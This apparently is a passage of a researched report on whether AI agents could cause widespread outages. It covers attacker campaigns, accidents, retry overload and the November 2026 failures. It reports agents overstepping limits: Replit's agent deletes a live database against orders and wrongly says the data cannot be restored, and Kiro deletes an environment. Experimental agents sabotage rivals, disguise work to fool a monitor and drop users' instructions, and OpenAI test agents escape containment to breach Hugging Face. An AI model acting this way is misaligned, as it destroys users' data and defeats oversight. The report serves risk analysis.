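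Political activists may want to expose or intimidate people. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking attacker who used a group of agents against European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The attacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a dark web site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. They also tampered with one victim's backups, which made recovery harder. Nothing in the account suggests a wide outage, but it would be hard to undo the harm to someone whose political views and personal details are now public.

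Saboteurs do want disruption. Taiwan's National Security Bureau has accused China of timing some of its hacking to coincide with military drills in order to "paralyse" the island, according to Blanchard and Satter. The bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese attacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025. Most attacks in a total that large presumably failed, and the figure doesn't measure how many used agents. But the bureau's claims suggest that at least one government believes it faces an opponent with the motive to cause a step 4 outage and the resources to keep trying.

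Among the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, "Impact", the category that covers interrupting systems or destroying data, made up only 2.8% of 13,873 observed actions. That figure measures how people used Claude, not what happened to their victims, and a saboteur could carry out the disruption itself without an AI model. Still, the low share fits the detailed cases, in which most attackers wanted information or money.

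Attackers who break in to spy or steal can later decide to do damage without breaking in again, so their original motive is weaker protection than it looks. A government that has spied on an electricity company for a year could order its team to shut the company down in a crisis, and states have ordered destructive attacks before. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's September report claimed they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers at the homes of an energy company's customers. If the claim was true, they could have used the chargers for sabotage, even though they were after money.

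If agents make campaigns cheaper to run, rare motives could also matter more. Suppose that 1,000 groups can run a campaign against dozens of organisations, and that 1% of them, or ten groups, want to cause an outage. If agents raise the number of capable groups to 10,000 and the percentage stays the same, 100 groups will want to cause one. The new groups may also have less reason for restraint. A state has to consider retaliation, and a professional criminal usually needs a victim who can still pay, but a lone attacker with a grudge may care about neither.

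### How soon weaker attackers catch up

The strongest models normally belong to companies that can monitor their use and ban attackers. But anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. After releasing one, the developer can't monitor every copy or take the model back, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. The time open models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a rough guide to how much time defenders have to prepare.

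In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the delay as the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that performs about as well.

AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with five attempts at each task. It also ran each model ten times through a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

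| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Simulated attack | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Estimated cost of one long attempt | $46 | $1.19 |

The open models were also cheaper to run, since one long attempt with either Claude Opus model cost about $85. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attack than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking when it came out. It must have been more than seven months behind the best closed models on long attacks, so the headline range doesn't cover every result.

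GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the attack and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If the problem was sustaining the plan, an attacker might get further by splitting the job among several agents, but these results don't show whether that would work. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. On the other hand, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

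Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are a bigger test of the estimate. When AISI tested these two closed models in April 2026, they made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. If open models caught up within the same four to seven months of that test, attackers could start using that level of skill without the developers' safeguards between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether this will happen. A large jump may take longer to copy than a small one, and the measurements of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro compare them only with closed models released up to February.

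To run a campaign, a group needs a program to coordinate its agents as well as a capable model. GTG-1002 had to build that program, but Anthropic says that free programs now reproduce much of it. This shortens the delay for weaker groups, which would otherwise need skilled programmers.

Many attackers also use closed models instead of waiting for open ones. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys to other people's AI accounts, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates switched to a victim's keys when they found them. These keys give an attacker free access to a current closed model and make the activity look like the account owner's. The company providing the model can still block requests or cut off the account if it notices the misuse. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests from the operator in the DeepSeek case, and that it had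 disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

The strongest models have been harder for attackers to reach. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased version of Claude, and all of them failed. In the hacking cases that Anthropic described in September, it found no malicious use of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and the attackers carried out those breaches with weaker ones.

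## The view that serious damage will come from accidents

On this view, agents can break something important without an attacker behind them or any aim that their users lack. They are dangerous in roughly the way that a hurried new employee with an administrator's password is, except that a company may have thousands of such agents. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, believes that companies are pushing complex systems to run faster and cheaper while paying too little attention to how they might fail. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies are "cutting out the cross checks" along with the tests and safeguards.

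Shared systems were already failing without agents. In five days of November 2026, accidental faults cut off email around the world, stopped most departing flights in the United States and delayed payments at the country's largest bank. No known attack by agents has caused as much disruption. It is hard to work out how much agents add to this existing risk.

### A wrong action with real permissions

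In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, which sells tools for people who want software without writing it themselves. He had told the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own mistake is poor evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Only one agent was involved, and its ordinary permissions let it delete the live data without bypassing any protection.

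The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the previous December. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system, and it decided to delete the environment and rebuild it. Amazon blamed user error. It said an engineer had wider permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with a person working by hand. It also said the interruption affected one service, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one region. Amazon said it now requires a second person to review access to live systems. Both accounts describe a single agent rather than several dividing work among themselves.

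The newspaper and Amazon can both be right, because Kiro chose to delete instead of repair, and its permissions determined how much it could delete. Tighter permissions would have prevented the damage, so Amazon's remedy makes sense even to someone who doubts its explanation. Neither this accident nor Replit's went past step 2 of the disruption scale.

Ordinary automation has done worse with similar access. In February 2026, a program meant to remove unused blocks of internet addresses at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many of the world's websites, treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all blocks. It withdrew about 1,100 before engineers stopped it, according to Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*. Some customers' applications were unreachable for up to six hours. In July, a bug in Microsoft's maintenance system removed network routes from far more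 devices than intended. PGH Networks' *Microsoft Blames the Latest M365 Outage on a Maintenance Bug* describes the error, drawing on press reports. Messageware (2026), a software vendor, says the system had a safety check, but a bug elsewhere had corrupted the data it relied on. At least 19 other companies' services failed as a result, and 16 of them still had problems after Microsoft declared the outage over.

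An engineer could in principle find the mistake in a cleanup program by reading it. An agent can respond to an unforeseen situation with an action that nobody programmed, so engineers can't review in advance everything it might do. But an agent might also do better than the Cloudflare program, because it could recognise that an empty value probably doesn't mean "delete everything".

None of these accidents came from agents dividing work. Groups could still make wrong actions more likely if one agent knows a reason to stop and the others don't act on it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. All four agents knew the facts favouring the wrong option, but the facts favouring the right one were split among them. In 400 trials per model, groups voted for the right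 option only 17–36% of the time with most Claude models, although a single agent with all the facts nearly always chose it. Groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, got about 85% right.

Anthropic deliberately made the shared facts misleading, so these percentages don't measure how often groups go wrong in ordinary work. But a group that manages servers could easily end up in the same position, with three agents that have classed a machine as a spare and one that has detected live payments going through it.

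### Retries and overload

Most programs retry failed requests. This usually helps, but during a large failure the retries can turn a partial outage into a complete one.

Suppose that a service receives *L* new requests a second and that a share *f* of all requests fails. If every failure leads to another attempt, and the same share of those attempts fails too, the total demand is

*L* + *fL* + *f*²*L* + … = *L*/(1 − *f*).

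For example, if 8,000 new requests arrive each second and *f* = 0.3, the total is 8,000/0.7, or about 11,400 a second. A service that can process 10,000 a second could handle the new requests alone, but not the repeats as well.

If the servers process 10,000 requests a second and 30% still fail, they complete 7,000 a second while 8,000 new ones arrive, so the backlog grows by 1,000 every second. After ten minutes, 600,000 requests are waiting. Even if engineers then repair the original fault instantly, the servers can handle only 2,000 extra requests a second, so clearing the backlog takes another five minutes. It takes longer if the waiting programs keep resending their requests, because rejecting them also uses capacity.

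A service is safe from this spiral as long as *f* stays below 1 − *L*/*C*, where *C* is its capacity. In the example that limit is 20%. If the service normally ran at half its capacity, it could survive a failure rate of up to 50%, but the company would pay for many machines that sit idle on a normal day. Engineers can also make programs wait for random intervals that get longer with each failure, or limit the number of retries. If retries can't exceed 10% of new requests, demand in the example never goes above 8,800.

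Agents can defeat such precautions by writing their own programs. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they soon created background programs that made requests 30 times a second. In one run the agents made 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted only 117 jobs.

None of the agents gained anything from jamming the system. Asking more often is a reasonable way for one agent to get its job accepted, but it fails when all the agents do it, and copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their own versions of a program the same name. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

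Agents that communicate may be less likely to cause this kind of accident than agents that work independently. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing the system, though it says the result would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate. The experiment also involved one small system, whereas public cloud platforms normally limit how many requests each customer can make. Those limits would work less well against a surge from thousands of customers' agents if each customer stayed within its limit.

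Agents could also cause trouble after a service comes back. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes a hypothetical case in which a hospital's purchasing agent orders supplies just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent orders again when the connection returns. Suppliers can prevent this by giving each order a fixed number and ignoring repeats. Staff also need a way to stop the agent without relying on the sign-in service that has just failed. A second delivery of supplies would do little harm, but a repeated payment or deletion could be much harder to reverse.

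### Agents with conflicting instructions

The fight over a shared codebase that Anderson mentions comes from the same Anthropic study. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use and wanted to study it under controlled conditions. It ran three copies of one Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each to convert a program on a fourth machine from Python to another language. Each copy had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, watching the copies for four hours each time.

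The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly found and stopped their rivals' work, and planted harmful code that looked like another agent's. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its version as the TypeScript one so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or the conflict remained unsettled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled. When Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled, they mostly did so within two hours.

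The high rate of truces makes Mythos 5 look safer than it was. In some runs, one agent locked the others out before later restoring their access. Anthropic warns that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action sooner. In several runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language made the program perform best, and the losers gave way. This settled the conflict peacefully, but the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions because of a bargain the agents had made among themselves. The agent working in Rust had also looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust.

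The sabotage counts as an unrequested attack because the agents intended it. Losing the service would be an accident, since all three agents were trying to improve it. One Mythos Preview agent predicted this, writing of an "infinite deploy war that makes prod [the live system] unusable".

Anthropic created this clash by giving the agents incompatible instructions and enough control to shut one another out. A company can avoid most such clashes by putting one person in charge of each live system and restricting each agent to its own part. These precautions are harder to apply when two departments, or a company and its supplier, send agents into the same system without telling each other. All the damage stayed within a few machines, so the experiment doesn't show that such a clash would spread to anything many organisations share.

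### Patching in a hurry

Agents might also cause outages in systems that they never touch. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that AI models have found thousands of software flaws in a few months. An attacker's agents may soon find the same flaws as a defender's agents, so companies want to fix them first. The faster companies change their systems, the less time they have to check that a change won't break something.

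*Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) reports that, according to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, AI tools are finding flaws at a "breakneck" speed, which forces the company to release fixes at once instead of testing them as carefully as it used to. Companies once saved such work for a weekend night, when few people were online, but many now do it in the middle of the week, so a bad fix affects more people.

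Suppose that a company makes 1,000 changes a year to an important system, and that one change in 5,000 causes a major outage. It can expect 0.2 outages a year, or one every five years. If fixing newly found flaws triples the number of changes, and shorter tests double the risk of each, it can expect 3,000 × 1/2,500 = 1.2 outages a year, six times as many. These figures are invented to illustrate how the effects of more changes and less testing multiply.

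A fix can do more immediate harm than the flaw it was meant to remove. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, though no AI agent was involved. But if a company tests a fix for another month and an attacker finds the flaw in the meantime, customers may lose data that no one can recover. Engineers can usually reverse a bad fix within a day or so, so a company could reasonably accept more outages in exchange for fewer break-ins. The worst case is a fix that fails at a supplier on which thousands of other companies depend, because those companies had no say in the decision.

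### The outages of November 2026

Many people thought the mid-November failures showed that AI agents had started to break the internet. Some stocked up on emergency supplies. Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing.

Microsoft has given the fullest explanation of its own failure. In July it tried to fix an earlier problem by changing the software on its gateway servers, which pass traffic to services such as Outlook and Teams. The change contained a bug that could freeze a server under certain kinds of heavy load. The change had been in use worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, which quotes the preliminary incident report. Microsoft's load tests missed the bug because they used older machines with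 fewer processor cores, where it was less likely to appear.

Early on November 12, Teams automatically switched to the gateway that also carried Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. About 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service, which by itself would have raised the load on each remaining server by about 16%. About 15 hours later, at peak US traffic, servers began to freeze. Microsoft's systems moved users from the frozen servers to others, which then froze too. More than 80% of the gateway servers in North America eventually stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the final report. If only a fifth of the servers are left, each has to carry five times its normal load.

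Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure but didn't. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that waiting traffic swamped servers as soon as engineers restored them, much as the backlog would in the retry example. The bug was months old, so engineers couldn't remove it by undoing the latest change. They had to take servers out of service, restart them, install a fix and restart them again before putting them back. Exchange Online was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes.

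Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI tools as the cause. It has an interest in ruling out AI tools, since it sells AI agents and Charles Lamanna, the executive who published the explanation, is in charge of them. But the explanation is detailed, and the sequence of events makes sense without an agent.

International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries. Some British hospitals cancelled operations and went back to paper records, which puts the outage at step 3 of the disruption scale and close to step 4. The Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm, estimated the losses at about $7 billion. Morningstar DBRS, a credit-rating agency, estimated insured losses at $300–500 million, according to Financial Express (2026). If both estimates are right, insurance would cover only about 4–7% of the losses.

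The US air traffic network failed on November 13 while L3Harris, the contractor that runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was replacing an old copper line with fibre in El Dorado, Arkansas. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports the FAA's figure of 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That rate, only 200–250 a second, overwhelmed older equipment and affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. Nearly all departures stopped for about five hours. Over three days the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

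On November 30, L3Harris blamed the outage on an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change to fibre. HPE, which made the equipment, disputes this. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports HPE's chief executive as saying that the device worked as L3Harris had configured it, with an unnecessary feature for sending messages to many destinations switched on. Neither company's account involves an AI agent or an attack, though some people had at first suspected the FAA's new AI tools. Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* notes that the network isn't connected to the internet, so an outside attacker would have needed someone inside an FAA building.

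JPMorgan Chase began having trouble with payments on November 16. The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions* reports that the bank blamed a software bug and said it had no evidence of an attack. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, citing Fox Business, reports that an FBI official traced the problem to software the bank had released that morning. Customers of other banks also noticed delays, mainly because they were sending money to Chase accounts or receiving it from them. Payments were back to normal by the evening.

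Three other organisations had outages within days of these. They gave little detail, so their causes are much harder to assess:

| Outage | Stated cause | Was it a hurried security fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Bug in a July fix, extra traffic and missing capacity | It began with a fix, but Microsoft had released that over several weeks |
| US air traffic | Router incompatibility after a line replacement | No, the old copper line was due for retirement |
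| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug, which an FBI official traced to that morning's release | Possibly, but the bank hasn't said what the release was for |
| United Airlines | Technical problem | Unknown |
| Apple | Technical problem | Unknown |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Technical problem | Unknown |

The best evidence for the patching explanation comes from officials. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that investigators had ruled out cyberattacks and that the failures occurred because companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before, Deutscher reports. Bank executives and NSA representatives told members of Congress much the same in closed briefings, according to three unnamed sources cited by The Washington Sun. The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости*, which relays that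 report in Russian, quotes an unnamed congressional official as saying that organisations were trying to install more fixes at once than their systems could take.

Their explanation fits the two best documented failures badly, though they may know things about the banks or the NSA that aren't public. Hurried patching can't explain the replacement of a copper line, and Microsoft's bug came from a fix that had gone through its normal release process. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were cascading failures of a decades-old kind and had nothing to do with AI writing or releasing code. That is probably right about Microsoft and the FAA, though it is too early to say about JPMorgan. Pressure to patch quickly may well be raising the general risk of outages without having caused the most disruptive ones that week.

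The timing is also weaker evidence of a common cause than it seemed. Downdetector, which collects outage reports from users, received nearly 6 million from the United States in the week to November 16, the highest weekly total in a year. Yet Walker reports that Downdetector counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five would be typical. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes New York magazine, which described the cluster as probably a "lumpy coincidence".

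### What usually causes a cloud outage

Control Plane, a company that tracks failures at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare, counted 18 major outages between January and November 10, 2026. Financial Express describes nine of them, with the causes that the tracker gives:

| Cause | Outages | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Power or cooling failure | Azure in February and May, AWS in May, Google in July and October | 6 to 22 hours |
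| Damage from drone strikes | AWS in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, from March | Still unresolved on November 10 |
| Software or configuration error | Cloudflare in February, Azure in April | 5 to 12 hours |

Seven of the nine outages began with physical damage or a loss of power or cooling. The drone strikes did the most lasting harm, because AWS couldn't restore some data that existed only in the two regions. Among other outages, a power interruption disrupted Azure services in Washington state in January, according to CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage*. Hicks and Collins, in *Why Localized Failures Go Global*, trace a worldwide Microsoft 365 outage in April to a fault in one place. Haranas says software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems caused more of the year's biggest outages than cyberattacks did.

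Major outages seem to have become more common. Control Plane has counted 62 since January 2020, including 18 in the first ten months of 2026. That leaves 44 in the six years before 2026, or about seven a year. Some of the increase may come from more thorough tracking. Lightning, drones and a failed backup generator explain several of the additional outages better than AI does.

This record could also include accidents by agents that aren't identified as such. One of the tracker's categories is "software bug or automation failure", which would apply whether an agent or a conventional program deleted the wrong environment. To find out how often agents cause outages, investigators would need to know who or what made each change, which permissions it had and whether a person reviewed it. Even that information might not settle every case, since Amazon and the Financial Times still disagreed about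 the cause of the Kiro interruption after both had identified the agent.

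## The view that the damage will stay limited

People who hold this view expect AI agents to break into more companies and to cost some of them a lot of money. They doubt that the damage will be wide or lasting, because a disaster requires further steps after a break-in and defenders can act at each one. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this view. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects treating it as a separate species. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expects the effects of more capable models, good or bad, to take decades because so many bottlenecks stand in the way.

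On this view, an agent needs much more than a flaw in a cloud platform to do lasting damage. It also has to keep its access while engineers look for it, and then do something they can't reverse from a backup. A criminal also has to make money from the attack. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by Kapoor and Narayanan in September 2026, argues that most cybercriminals use surprisingly simple technology and find it harder to make money from a break-in than to break in. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly finds that criminals stick with what works and innovate only when it pays. But RUSI attributes this to an effectively unlimited supply of poorly protected victims, which gives little reason to expect limited damage.

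Bottlenecks can also slow defenders more than attackers. Approvals, budgets and rules cause many of the delays when a hospital or bank adopts a new technology. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, points out that an attacker's model doesn't need permission from a change advisory board, the committee that approves changes to a company's live systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They think hacking has unusual properties that let agents do it autonomously, and that better agents could plausibly tip the balance towards attackers. They therefore want companies and governments to act urgently, and their optimism depends on that happening.

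### Ordinary failures of security

Many security practitioners see the July attack on Hugging Face as a series of familiar mistakes. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, notes that human attackers already exploit flaws, steal credentials and move between systems in much the same way. The attack stood out because the agents chose and combined these steps themselves over several days.

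Recorded Future thinks OpenAI should have relied more on other protections because it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Strict network isolation could have kept the agents off the internet, even after they exploited a zero-day in the server that supplied their software packages. Separate credentials would have made a stolen key less useful elsewhere. The agents also used a lot of computing power looking for a way out, and a spending limit or an automatic shutdown might have cut that search short. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the attack.

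The agents gained administrative access to Hugging Face's internal and live systems, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models, datasets or software. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, apparently related to the tests they were trying to pass. Kapoor and Narayanan describe agents like these as "far from causing serious harm". That fairly describes what these agents did, but an intruder with the same access and a different aim might have tampered with files that other companies download.

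The agents also made a lot of noise. Hamiel's *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events and advises defenders to use such noise to catch intruders quickly. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* adds that stealth is hard for a model to learn, because nobody has published a large collection of examples and training on programming tasks doesn't reward avoiding detection. But developers or attackers could add such a reward. Noise also helps only if someone responds to it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among its repairs a better alert system that contacts a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the old one was slower.

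Known defences often go unused. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. OpenAI knew that it was testing models for their hacking ability, and it had plenty of money and expertise. Organisations that run industrial equipment often have less of both. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a 2024 survey of 150 of them, in which only 15% installed security fixes at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about as many worried about downtime. The worry is reasonable, since stopping a control system to update it can interrupt service.

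Hugging Face drew a less comforting lesson from the attack, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company that leaves an old server exposed for a month is more likely to be attacked if agents can check thousands of servers in an afternoon than if an attacker has to find the server by hand. Someone who considers the July attack an ordinary security failure can therefore still expect many more like it.

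### The price of working in groups

Groups of agents waste a lot of effort. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered from the July attack belonged to failed attempts. Agents in a group can also duplicate or sabotage one another's work. Hamiel thinks cost will restrain attackers, because nobody will spend a million dollars on a ten-thousand-dollar task.

*The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) quotes an example from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. If four agents finish a job in half the time one would take, the customer pays twice as much. More generally, if *n* agents together work *s* times as fast as one, the job costs *n*/*s* times as much.

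An attacker may be willing to pay that price for speed, because a stolen credential works only until someone cancels it. The mathematical proof that OpenAI announced in September took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or up to 880,000 hours of agent time, which is about a century for a lone agent. Even if nine-tenths of that work was wasted, a lone agent would have needed about ten years to do the rest. Attackers who use stolen accounts don't pay for their agents.

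Recorded Future argues that an agent can work without the fatigue and coordination overhead that limit human attackers, and that the July operation needed only a few successful routes to do real damage. Kim and colleagues found a "coordination tax" in groups of agents, but they were comparing groups with a lone agent, while Recorded Future was comparing agents with people. Both claims can be true, because a group of agents can waste more effort than one agent and still be far faster than a team of human hackers.

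The waste may also shrink as models improve. In Anthropic's tests, groups of Mythos 5 agents worked together better than groups of some older Claude models. The inefficiency of today's groups is therefore a poor reason to expect that damage will still be limited in a few years.

The claim that a catastrophe is unlikely is weaker than the claim that coordination makes no difference. Someone could believe that dividing the work makes data thieves twice as fast and still expect their victims to recover within a week. Kapoor and Narayanan hold something like the weaker claim. They include groups of agents among the advances that might affect cybersecurity, and they call the effect of AI on cyber risk very uncertain. Fetterman, of Cisco's threat-research team, sees early evidence that groups are effective in attacks, with gains that depend on the task and how well the agents coordinate. To test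 whether coordination makes a difference, researchers have to give a group and a lone agent the same computing budget.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use agents too, and they start with better information. TechRadar's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense*, by an executive at Dream, which investigated the Taiwan attack, says defenders "already own the map" that attackers must discover. A company can give its agents its source code and a list of every machine it runs, while an intruder has to work these out from outside.

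This advantage has produced results. *The Making of a Mythos*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found flaws that led to 271 fixes in one version of Firefox. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that a Microsoft system combining several models found 16 new flaws in Windows networking code, four of them critical. But the same issue reports that attackers have also used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day flaw that let them bypass two-factor sign-in. Google's threat researchers confirmed this with high confidence, and the newsletter calls it the first documented case of its kind.

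*Cybersecurity after Mythos* gives a reason to think defenders will stay ahead. If each flaw in a program is harder to find than the last, defenders who get a powerful model early can remove the easy ones before attackers catch up. Anthropic has tried to give them that head start through Project Glasswing, which let Amazon, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations use Mythos before the public could. But the article also notes that most security risks aren't zero-days. Finding flaws in software doesn't address risks such as administrators reusing passwords.

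Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* predicts that defenders will learn of far more weaknesses than they can repair. In April 2026, Resilient Cyber reported that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. That figure probably predates or omits the 271 Firefox fixes, because they would be more than 1% of any total below 27,100, and Anthropic had spoken of "thousands" of serious flaws. A later issue of Resilient Cyber said the research company VulnCheck could tie only one entry in the public catalogue of flaws directly to Glasswing. Both counts came within weeks of the announcement, when many software makers had barely had time to check what Mythos had found, so they are weak evidence about the pace of repairs since then.

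A simple model shows why repairs matter. Suppose attackers' agents could find 100 flaws in a widely used product. Defenders find a share *d* of them first, the maker fixes a share *r* of those, and a share *i* of customers install the fixes in time. The average customer still has 100 × (1 − *dri*) of these flaws.

| Found first (*d*) | Fixed (*r*) | Installed (*i*) | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|
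| 80% | 90% | 100% | 28 |
| 80% | 90% | 50% | 64 |
| 80% | 90% | 15% | 89 |
| 80% | 1% | 100% | 99 |

In the bottom row, finding every flaw instead of 80% of them would lead to less than one additional fix. The model weights all flaws equally, but a sensible company fixes the most dangerous ones first, so its risk should fall faster than its number of flaws.

Releasing a fix can also make things worse for customers who don't install it. Expel's *Anthropic Mythos what to know part two* warns that a fix shows attackers exactly where to look. Researchers at the University of Toronto built an experimental worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and had it use AI models to choose its attacks. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of an isolated test network in seven days. It also used three flaws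 from public warnings too recent to be in its models' training data. Trevor Horwitz, TrustNet's head of security, expects real networks to be harder to spread through because they are messy and inconsistent. But his examples include old systems, which are easier targets when nobody updates them.

Defenders don't always have the same tools as attackers. When Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved malicious code, so the company switched to an open-weight model.

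The companies whose failure would do the widest damage are probably the best protected. Several of the largest cloud providers had early access to Mythos, and they can update many of their own machines without waiting for customers. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) warns that a "long tail" of other systems will never get fixes, because there is a limit to how fast organisations can change what they run. That leaves attackers with many targets, most of them small. But some widely shared systems are much less protected than a cloud platform. The newsletter that reported Microsoft's results also describes a worm that compromised 42 packages from TanStack, a set of components for building websites, in six minutes. The newsletter doesn't say that AI agents were involved.

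### Whether lessons spread

Public failures can make later ones less likely. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the July attack to the Morris worm of 1988. A graduate student released a program to measure the size of the internet, and a bug made it overwhelm about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The shock led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. The essay argues that people should expect incidents like the July attack and "even welcome" them.

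Kapoor and Narayanan similarly expect AI's abilities to grow gradually enough for dangerous behaviour to become visible before it can do serious harm, and they think the summer's incidents fit that pattern. Agents misbehaved while they were still bad at hiding it, and the public reaction was fierce. Kapoor and Narayanan say it is not yet clear whether companies will change their behaviour in response.

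Hugging Face and OpenAI have begun making changes. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and tightened the controls on its computing clusters. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its findings and suggest improvements. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a new system for reporting such cases.

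Other companies can learn from an incident only if they hear about it in enough detail. The security think tank IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) counted three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models by early August and found that questions about monitoring and disclosure standards were still open. Even OpenAI was slow to contain the problem. Fetterman writes that its agents began breaking out of their closed environments in June and that this continued for several months. The six later disclosures don't show whether the risk was rising or falling, because a company that searches its old records will find incidents that predate its repairs.

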